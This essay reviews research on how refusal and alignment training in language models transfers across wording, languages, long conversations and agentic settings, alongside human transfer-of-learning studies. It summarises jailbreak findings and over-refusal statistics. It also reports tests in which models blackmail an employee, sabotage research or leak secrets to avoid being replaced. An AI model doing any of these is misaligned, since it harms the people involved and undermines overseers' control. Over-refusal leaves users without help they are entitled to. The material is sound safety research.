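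The explanation is that noisy and clear patches are hard to judge for different reasons. A noisy patch is hard to judge because of the speckle, so people need to learn to filter it out. Amplifying the whole image doesn't help, because it amplifies the speckle too. A clear patch is hard to judge because the signal is faint compared with the random activity of the visual system, so amplification helps. Dosher and Lu argue that practice on noisy patches improves only the filter, which clear patches hardly require. Practice on clear patches improves amplification, and it also improves the filter because it shows people exactly what the target looks like.

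For these observers, practice under hard conditions did not prepare them for easy ones, although it would have been reasonable to expect that it would. Dosher and Lu mention finding a similar pattern in a later task with moving images. But the evidence that clear practice trains the filter is the same transfer that this training is supposed to explain. The figures of 15 to 25 blocks also come from fitting a mathematical model of the observer. In a simpler comparison of thresholds before and after, one of the three people who started with clear patches showed no reliable transfer, and the person with the largest gain had begun with unusually poor vision for the task.

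The general idea is somewhat loose, like the contrast model, because anyone can decide after an experiment which source was cleaner. In Yamaguchi's first experiment, the source that seemed better had more features, not fewer. Bassok and Holyoak avoided this problem by reading the textbooks first, predicting which topic would transfer, and then changing how they taught the equations to see whether transfer changed too. They note that because they never told the physics students that the equations might apply, they can't say whether those students were unable to use them on algebra problems or just didn't think of it, as happened to many people with the fortress story.

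### Two kinds of refusal in a language model

A language model may refuse a question because the answer could be harmful or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked inside the model for what these two kinds of refusal have in common and found an asymmetry.

Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one example, the question that calls for a knowledge refusal asks how to find the phone number of a character in a made-up novel, and the one that calls for a safety refusal asks for the number of someone living in the user's apartment building. The two harmless versions ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and of the building's management office. They kept only sets in which all six of their models refused the first two questions and answered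 the other two. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three as released and three with additional refusal training.

For each question, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. They then trained a classifier, a simple statistical program, to tell from this activity whether the question called for a safety refusal or was the harmless match of one that did. They tested this classifier on knowledge refusals without any further training, and also trained one on knowledge refusals and tested it on safety refusals. Random guessing would be right half the time.

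Classifiers trained on safety refusals were right about knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time. Accuracy in the other direction was 58% to 63%. Knowledge refusals were easier to detect in general, since classifiers trained on them were about 95% accurate, compared with 82% to 86% for those trained on safety refusals. This explains only part of the gap, because the transfer scores are still 0.66 to 0.80 from safety to knowledge and 0.24 to 0.39 from knowledge to safety when guessing counts as the untrained result. Son and colleagues found the same imbalance in two newer models, after reversing the order of the additional training, and with a separate set of 125 matched examples.

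These results also show how a symmetrical measure can miss an asymmetry. The researchers calculated the average change in internal activity for each kind of refusal and compared the directions of the two changes. In each model, the similarity peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This number is the same whichever kind of refusal comes first, so it can't show that the classifiers transferred far better one way than the other.

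Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals depend more on a signal common to both kinds of refusal, while knowledge refusals also involve something specific to them, which matches the reusable-part explanation. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals might instead learn to detect invented names, which would make it very accurate on knowledge questions and nearly useless on safety. This probably doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, because in the Llama model with additional training, artificially adding either of the two changes to the internal activity made the model refuse many more harmless questions of both types.

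This result shows transfer of a classifier. Only the classifiers were trained, and the models stayed fixed, so it doesn't show that training a model to refuse harmful requests will make it better at admitting ignorance, or that training it to admit ignorance would help less with refusal.

The paper has some evidence on that question, from the tests Son and colleagues ran to choose their models. They trained one copy of each released model only to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and another only on safety, which included avoiding over-refusal. They then tested every copy on both skills. The table gives transfer scores calculated from their results. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the trivia questions from TriviaQA, both standard tests.

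| Model | Knowledge training: refusing harmful requests | Safety training: refusing trivia questions | Safety training: avoiding wrong trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.68 |

Measured by refusals alone, safety training transferred better than knowledge training in all three models, which matches the classifier results. But a model that refuses more trivia questions has not necessarily become better at recognising what it doesn't know. After safety training, Llama's refusals rose from 17% to 32% of the questions, while its wrong answers fell only from 19.8% to 19.2%. Nearly all the new refusals replaced correct answers. Knowledge training had a similar side effect on safety, raising Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 10 percentage points and its over-refusals by 33. Measured by wrong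 answers avoided, safety training still transferred better than knowledge training in Qwen, but worse in Llama and Gemma.

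## Which situations refusal training covers

Son and colleagues' results leave open what a model learns from examples of refusal. In an example from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. A model trained to refuse this request could learn to refuse because the video would deceive people. It could also learn to refuse requests that mention videos and products, or requests in English. The example has all of these features, and training rewards the refusal whichever one the model relies on.

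If the model has learned to respond to the harm, refusal should carry over to any wording or language it understands, and the model should make mistakes only when the harm is hard to judge. If it has learned surface features of the training examples, it may write the script for the fake testimonial when somebody asks in Latvian, and it will also decline innocent requests that share those features. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

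In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called the first kind of mistake mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may be able to carry out kinds of requests that its safety training never covered. On this account, safety fails on requests that the training examples don't cover, and the obvious remedy is to add more examples. Later experiments, however, show that models sometimes fail even when their internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and that adding examples can cause new mistakes.

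### Rewording

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. They gave 16 models ten tries at every version and counted a version as a failure if the model gave harmful help at least once. Every model failed more often on its worst form than on commands. The gap ranged from 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably better, and in three of the eight model families the larger one had the wider gap. But ten tries is a severe test, and the gap for the small Gemma-2 2B was 60 points with ten tries and 24 with one.

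The models still seem to represent the harm after the rewording. Klerings and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to tell harmful commands from harmless lookalikes, and it was right about 70% of the time on both new commands and the other forms. In Gemma-2 2B they also found an internal feature that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request in the other forms that it had previously answered, whereas strengthening random features changed only about 18% of those answers. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless lookalikes it had answered before. Refusal in this model seems to depend on harm and command phrasing together.

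A classifier with 70% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, could miss a partial loss of recognition. The training experiment is stronger evidence. Klerings and colleagues examined three open collections of training data and found that commands made up 59% to 87% of the commands and questions in each. So they trained three copies of a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B: one without refusal examples, one with refusals of commands only, and one with refusals of requests in many forms.

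The copy trained on commands never failed on commands, but on its worst form it failed on 85% of requests. On that same form, the copy with no refusal examples failed on 90% and the copy trained on mixed examples failed on 8%. If the mixed copy stands in for direct training, the transfer score from commands is 0.06 for that form, between 0.21 and 0.55 for five other forms, and 1.1 for plain statements. Refusal training on commands therefore carried over fully to plain statements, partly to five other forms, and hardly at all to the worst one.

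Mixing the forms raised failures on commands from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because fewer of the refusal examples were now commands, while the rest of the training data still rewarded obeying commands. They did not train a copy on one of the other forms alone, so the experiment can't show whether refusal transfers better from commands to other forms or from other forms to commands.

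### Another language and back

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in the worst language tested. These figures count any reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even a useless one. In English, harmful and harmless requests formed fairly distinct clusters in the model's internal activity, but in the languages with the least training data they almost overlapped. In those languages, unlike with reworded requests, the model may not recognise the harm at all.

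Ivanova tested a finished model, but Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani trained their own to test transfer in both directions (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, 2026). They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which someone else had removed the refusal behaviour, and trained twelve copies, each on 2,889 harmful requests in a different European language. The training made a refusal more likely and a harmful answer less likely. They then tested every copy in all twelve languages.

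Training in English cut the rate of harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%, while training in Latvian cut the rate in English only from 74.7% to 35%. The table gives transfer scores calculated from these results and those for three other languages.

| Other language | From English to it | From it to English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Polish | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Lithuanian | 1.04 | 0.65 |
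| Latvian | 1.04 | 0.54 |

The score from English is at least 0.94 for all eleven languages, while the score to English falls as low as 0.54. This is a directional asymmetry in refusal training itself, which Son and colleagues could not show with their classifiers.

The copy trained on English was slightly safer in Latvian than the copy trained on Latvian, which still gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the Latvian requests. The most likely explanation is that the model learned less from the Latvian examples because it is worse at Latvian, much as Yamaguchi's students may have learned less from the response box. This explanation has little to do with similarity. The training sets also differ in content, because the researchers generated the requests separately in each language, and that could explain the result instead. Or the English examples may have revived what was left of Llama's original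 safety training, which the starting model had been through.

English training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model may have learned a stock refusal more than a judgment about harm. The good result also did not hold in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests after English training, against 1.5% after training in all twelve languages, for a score of about 0.74. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also found that safety learned from widely used languages doesn't reliably transfer to other languages unless training includes some examples in them.

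### Longer conversations

In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" over a long exchange. Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured this decline in GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing after being refused. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

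The study used only two opening requests, so the exact rates may not hold for other topics. The decline also mixes two effects, since a model may become less likely to refuse and may also keep giving unsafe replies once it has given one.

Context length alone probably doesn't explain when safety training fails. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe medical guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. After a safe first reply, the second was unsafe 21.5% to 79.9% of the time, depending on the kind of follow-up. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the input of models working as agents, and their refusal rates changed unpredictably, rising in some models.

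There is some evidence that safety training transfers better from conversations to single exchanges than the reverse. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, models trained on single exchanges with two different methods scored about 73 for safety on single exchanges but only 27 and 24 in conversations. Training on conversations improved safety in both settings. *TRACE* (2026) also reports that safety learned from conversations holds up on single requests. The apparent asymmetry may arise partly because every conversation has a first exchange, so training on conversations includes some training on single requests. The training methods compared in *SaFeR-Steer* also differ in more than conversation length.

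### Who is targeted

A model may refuse to insult one group of people but not another. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, partly on ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups. They conclude that models protect racial and religious groups better than disabled people. In the most striking case, Airavata-7B, an Indian model, gave unsafe replies to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% of all hostile prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data has fewer examples about disability, but could not check.

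The 8.99% is the highest rate for any group in any of the models. For better-trained models, the evidence of uneven protection is thin. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.20% of hostile prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. But when a second model judged the same replies, Llama's overall unsafe rate rose from 0.11% to 1.12%. The gaps between groups are much smaller than this disagreement between judges, so they deserve little weight.

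The evidence of excessive caution is better because the two judges agreed closely about refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts. The older Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

Because Al Hasan and Biswas tested finished models, their figures don't show whether refusal learned from attacks on one group transfers to another.

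### Refusal that reaches too far

Over-refusal is the unwanted transfer of refusal to harmless requests. Xue and colleagues attribute it to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful training examples. One such example, a request for a fake testimonial, also contains the words "can you help me", a plan to make a video and a wish to promote a product. Training a model to refuse the request teaches it to associate all of these with refusal.

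To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 that had seldom refused anything. Before training, it refused 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them, and when harmless examples got four times the weight of harmful ones, it still refused 71%. With the same weighting, it refused 45% of looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details. This is what feature overlap predicts, since refusal weakens as the shared features disappear.

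Single words can have the same effect in models not specially trained for an experiment. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that models refused and replaced one suspicious-looking word with a harmless synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

Xue and colleagues propose fixing this by choosing the harmless examples differently. Developers often use general ones, such as the roughly 22,000 instructions from the Alpaca collection. Xue and colleagues used only 248, which they built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers, so that the model saw the same harmless features in both harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the share of requests that the Llama 3 model refused.

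| Requests | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

The matched examples almost eliminated the absurd refusals of maths problems and lowered safety by only a few points, but they did not solve the problem of refusing harmless requests that look suspicious. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but their tables show this in only 2 of 20 comparisons. They also identified refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can cause a reply that apologises and then helps to be counted as a refusal.

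Models can be safe without over-refusing this much. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of unsafe replies to harmful ones. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of harmful ones, while the rates for Airavata-7B were 40.7% and 11.7%. Among newer models, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is very safe on single harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Its later Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

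### Training on the same intent in different forms

If models fail on unfamiliar forms, developers can add harmful requests in those forms to the training data. But if only harmful requests appear in them, the model learns to treat the form itself as a reason to refuse. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, avoid this by putting 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven forms. They group together all versions of a request, which share a single intent. In the training answers, the model first restates the plain request, then either refuses or helps.

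Both the restatement and the shared forms helped. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests that a standard test had altered in five ways. Without the training, the model refused 22.1% of them. Training with the restatement, but with harmless requests left in plain form, raised the rate to 47.5%. Training that put harmful and harmless requests in the same forms, but without the restatement, raised it to 43.6%. Combining the two raised it to 63.6%, but the model then also refused 69.7% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 25.7%.

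One of their two further methods works on the over-refusal directly. For each version of a request, it computes a score *s*, which is the model's preference for its likeliest refusing word over its likeliest answering word at the point where the decision falls. Training then adds a penalty:

Penalty = variance of *s* within the group + γ × shortfall from the margin

The first term pushes the model to make the same decision about every version of a request. The second pushes the average score across those versions above a set margin if the intent is harmful and below the negative of that margin if it is harmless, and γ sets the weight of this second term. Trained with both terms, Qwen refused 46.7% of the altered harmful requests and its over-refusal fell to 17.4%, a result neither term achieved alone.

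The other method adds a second round of training, in which the harmless requests return to their plain form. It kept refusals of altered harmful requests at 63.7% and reduced over-refusal to 56.0%. When Wu and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds, Qwen refused only 22.2% of those harmful requests, about the same as before any training.

The most important test used 15 families of disguised requests that were absent from the training. Averaged over Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the share of these requests that obtained harmful help fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with the two-round method and to 12.4% with the penalty. The protection therefore extended well beyond the kinds of request used in training.

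Some of the gain may still come from general caution. Over-refusal rose in all three models with the two-round method, and in Llama and Mistral with the penalty. For the 15 new families, Wu and colleagues report only how often harmful requests succeeded. A model that refused every request in an unusual form would do very well on that measure, so the test also needs harmless requests from the same 15 families. Qwen with the penalty is the best evidence that something more than caution transferred, because it became safer on the new families while refusing fewer harmless requests.

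### Feature overlap or failure to notice

Feature overlap explains more of these results. It accounts for both kinds of mistake, since a model that relies on surface features will comply with harmful requests that lack them and refuse harmless requests that contain them. It also fits the drop in refusals as Xue and colleagues' rewrites moved away from the training examples, and the effect of changing a single word. It is weakest at explaining transfer between languages, because a model trained in English refused in Latvian at least as well as one trained in Latvian, despite the lack of shared words. Overlap can explain that result only if the relevant features are the model's internal representations of meaning, which researchers would have to measure before the test.

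Failure to notice fits the rewording results in one respect. The models in Klerings and colleagues' experiment seemed to have the relevant information but not act on it, like the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't use it. If that is the problem, a hint should help, and sometimes it does. *SafeMT* (2025) found that reminders during a conversation can restore a model's safety policies. In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting Qwen to work out the user's intention before answering raised refusals of altered harmful requests from 22.1% to 43.2% without additional training.

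But the same prompt raised Qwen's over-refusal from 25.7% to 64.1%. A useful hint helps a student solve the problem without leading them to apply the fortress story to unrelated problems. The prompt may have worked mainly as another cue to refuse.

A better experiment would test two copies of a model, only one of which has had refusal training, on harmful and matched harmless requests in a form left out of that training. Each copy would see every request with and without a neutral reminder to consider what the user wants. If the trained copy had only failed to notice harmful intent, the reminder should make it refuse more of the harmful requests and no more of the harmless ones. If it refused more of both, the reminder would be acting as a surface cue. If the untrained copy improved just as much, the reminder would be working as an instruction, with no help from the refusal training.

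## Teaching reasons against teaching responses

Wu and colleagues made refusal spread further by training on each request in many forms. Another approach is to teach the principle behind the right responses, in the hope that the learner can apply it to situations the examples didn't cover. Psychologists tried this on people long before AI developers tried it on language models.

### Principles and examples in people

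The psychologist Charles Judd disagreed with Thorndike and argued that learning transfers when people grasp it as a general principle. *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908) describes his experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Only one group had heard a full explanation of this effect, called refraction. Both groups did about equally well at first, since everyone still had to learn to throw the dart. When the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

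The result became famous, but Judd published no scores, didn't report how many boys took part, and matched the groups only by teachers' opinions of how bright the boys were. Hendrickson and Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 eighth-grade boys in *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target* (1941). They used an air gun because their darts tended to bounce off the water. Each boy shot at a target 6 inches down until he could hit it three times in a row, then at one 2 inches down. A third of the boys got no explanation, a third read a short account of refraction, and a third read the same account plus a sentence on how depth changes the effect. The table shows the average number of shots the boys in each group needed.

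| Explanation | Target at 6 inches | Target at 2 inches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that knowing the theory helps transfer. Boys given the fullest explanation needed 1.37 fewer shots than boys given none on the first target and 1.40 fewer on the second, so the theory helped about as much before the depth changed as afterwards. Every group needed about 3.1 fewer shots on the second target than on the first. No group started at the second target's depth of 2 inches, so some of that improvement may have come from the shallower target being easier rather than from earlier practice. The 1.40-shot lead is the only difference between groups that is more than twice its standard error.

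In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak went back to the tumour problem to see what would make students use a story without a hint. They first tried to get students to extract the principle from a single story by having them summarise it, stating the principle outright, or adding a diagram. None of these helped much. They then gave students two different stories with the same kind of solution and asked how the stories were alike. These students were more likely to solve the tumour problem, and those who described the shared principle well did best. Stating the principle or adding a diagram was also very helpful when students had two stories.

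The link between a good description and a later solution doesn't prove that one caused the other, because more able students may do both better. The comparison of one story with two is stronger evidence, since the experimenters decided who got one story and who got two. It suggests that a principle helps little until the learner has more than one example of it. The tests also came soon after the stories, so they can't show how long the benefit lasts.

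### Advice that changed what a model did

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving when they acted on their own. In one of their tests, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. In the other two tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

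The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and collected responses. They kept about 10,000 in which the model did not choose the unethical option, totaling roughly 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Supervised fine-tuning on these examples reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the tests.

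Next the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The responses again avoided the unethical option but discussed the model's values and obligations more. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%. The pattern held when they cut the sets to 8,000 examples each, so the amount of data does not explain it. Expanding this kind of training set to about 85 million tokens reduced misconduct to about 1%.

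The most surprising result was that 3 million tokens of examples much less like the test reduced misconduct as much as the 85-million-token set did. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval. In the training response, Claude declines to pick a threshold. It discusses what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

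The transfer score for the advice depends heavily on which direct training it is compared with. Against the 85-million-token set, it is (22 − 1) ÷ (22 − 1), or 1. Against the first set of examples, which had the right actions but less explanation, it is 21 ÷ 7, or 3. Thorndike expected practice on the target to be at least as good as equal practice elsewhere. The score of 3 does not refute him, because the advice examples had much better responses and so the practice was not equal. Anyone who reports a transfer score for safety training should therefore also say how good the direct training was.

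The advice-trained model also did better than the others on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit for misaligned behaviour, which is broader than the original tests. This result matters more than the tie on those tests, because a developer can lower the score on a known test by training on copies of it, which makes the test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the blackmail test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

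A further experiment shows that the effect of training on ethical advice depends on how the answers are written. To produce the advice examples, Claude drafted a dilemma, improved it, answered it under an instruction to follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why), and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the improvement of the dilemmas, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error, but it was 19% when they left out the final rewrite. Advice without the rewrite therefore had a transfer score of only about 0.14 against the 85-million-token set.

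### The constitution, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, and that they could teach such reasoning more directly. They also suspected that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. So they used synthetic document training, in which Claude wrote blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers trained a base model on these and then on general chat examples.

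Training on a large set of documents and stories, none of them about blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The 65% is for the blackmail test alone and a model with little other training, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 22%.) In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories showed characters handling criticism, setting boundaries and staying calm, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

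Models learned the constitution less well when the researchers turned the same documents into conversations, in which a user asked a question and the assistant replied with the document's content. The gap was clear on factual questions and small on open-ended questions about values. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not merely memorised it.

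The effect of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so this training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would be to train the model on tasks that reward something else.

Their last experiment used ordinary chat tasks for harmlessness training and didn't teach reasons. They left the users' requests unchanged, but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and made the system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, longer and more varied. Misconduct on the agentic tests then fell faster during training. They call the reduction substantial in the introduction, but describe the improvement as small though significant in the results section. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed.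 The model still behaved better in tests that required tools, even though it had never practised using them in this training. Perhaps the unused tools kept the model from learning to behave safely only in plain chats.

### Choosing what an example teaches

Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer things that ordinary people can afford, but only has examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These examples fit the intended value, but they also fit a preference for American things or only a taste in cheese. Li and colleagues used this example to show how Model Spec Midtraining can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

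Researchers wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One explained the model's cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about the first version and another copy on synthetic documents about the second, then trained both copies on the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese examples.

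A model that has read many documents praising affordability may favour cheap things whatever it later learns about cheese. To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples, the combination has to do more than the two parts separately. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested for this with a simple calculation:

Extra effect = (documents and examples − documents only) − (examples only − neither)

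Each term is the strength of the value in a model with that training. A positive result means that the cheese examples had more effect on a model that had been trained on the documents. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, testing both values in each. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a clear effect for American values and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed the reverse. The team trained each version only once and did not have all of the original data or scoring code. Still, it seems that the effect seen in the cheese experiment can occur but that developers can't count on it.

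The results for misconduct are more impressive. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on documents about the spec and then on single exchanges that complied with it. In the test, the models again acted as a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced, this time with a chance to leak secrets or put an employee in danger. The table shows how often they took a harmful action.

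| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5, combining documents and examples reduced misconduct far more than either did alone. On Qwen3, examples with written reasoning also did well, and with enough of them the advantage of the documents disappeared, since both methods brought misconduct close to zero. In their own tests of the released models, Baines and colleagues measured 3% and 11% for the combination, so the main result holds up.

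But a few bad examples undid much of this improvement. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with ones that violated the spec. Replacing 2% raised Qwen2.5's misconduct rate from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%, the same as with no alignment training. The documents still gave some protection, since a model trained without them misbehaved 65% of the time when 2% of its examples were bad. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the examples were bad.

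They found the same weakness in a setting they invented to avoid overlap with the models' earlier training. The model's task was to assign trading ships' crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter favoured the cheapest crew. When the charter and the price conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model described the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally.

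### A negative result from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 fictional documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each showed an AI choosing a good action over a bad one and explained why it avoided the alternative. A second copy learned from 230,000 documents in which the AI chose the bad action, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

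On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one that had read about good AIs scoring highest. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents a little less. In conversation tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs usually scored about the same. In agentic tests, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores of all three copies were indistinguishable.

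This looks like a direct contradiction of Anthropic's results, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| Documents | Amount | Training afterwards | Agentic misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution and stories | Hundreds of millions of tokens | General chat examples | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| A spec on self-preservation | 41 million tokens | Exchanges that follow the spec | Fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
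| Scenarios with well-behaved AIs | About 340 million tokens | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | No clear change |

The amount of text can't explain the difference, because the smallest set had one of the largest effects. The content may explain some of it. Anthropic's documents mostly discussed how Claude should behave, and the spec documents discussed the model under training. OpenAI's described various fictional AIs. A model could learn from descriptions of fictional AIs that some AIs behave well without learning that it is one of them. But Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct with 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs.

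The later training is a better explanation. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples that put the same spec into practice, and Anthropic's general chat examples at least included some about harmlessness. OpenAI's model went straight to training that rewarded correct answers. Baines and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. They took a version of Google's Gemma 4 that had learned the charter and trained two copies on the same ambiguous cases, one with example decisions and the other with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Compared with a control, the documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points in the first copy but only 8 in the second, which mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

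The models also differed. OpenAI's may have had less room to improve, since all three copies did far better on the multiple-choice questions than the models in the study that first used those documents. No published experiment has combined Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's later training, or OpenAI's documents with Anthropic's later training, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown.

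The two companies' results also disagree less than they first appear to. OpenAI ran a version of the blackmail test too, but counted it as a conversation test. In that test, the one most like Anthropic's, the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the copy trained on documents about bad ones, and both behaved substantially better than the copy trained on neither. To explain why even the documents about bad AIs helped, OpenAI suggests that any reading about AI alignment may make the subject more salient to the model.

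Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* falls between the two. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended character, on advice-style conversations that showed that character, or on both. They tested it in four settings unlike the training, including long conversations with a simulated client with delusions. The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests and the documents on most. The documents were much better at teaching the model to list its intended traits, but early versions of the model could list them without reliably showing them in conversation. For many weeks, the team got no benefit from documents, often because the training damaged the model's other abilities.

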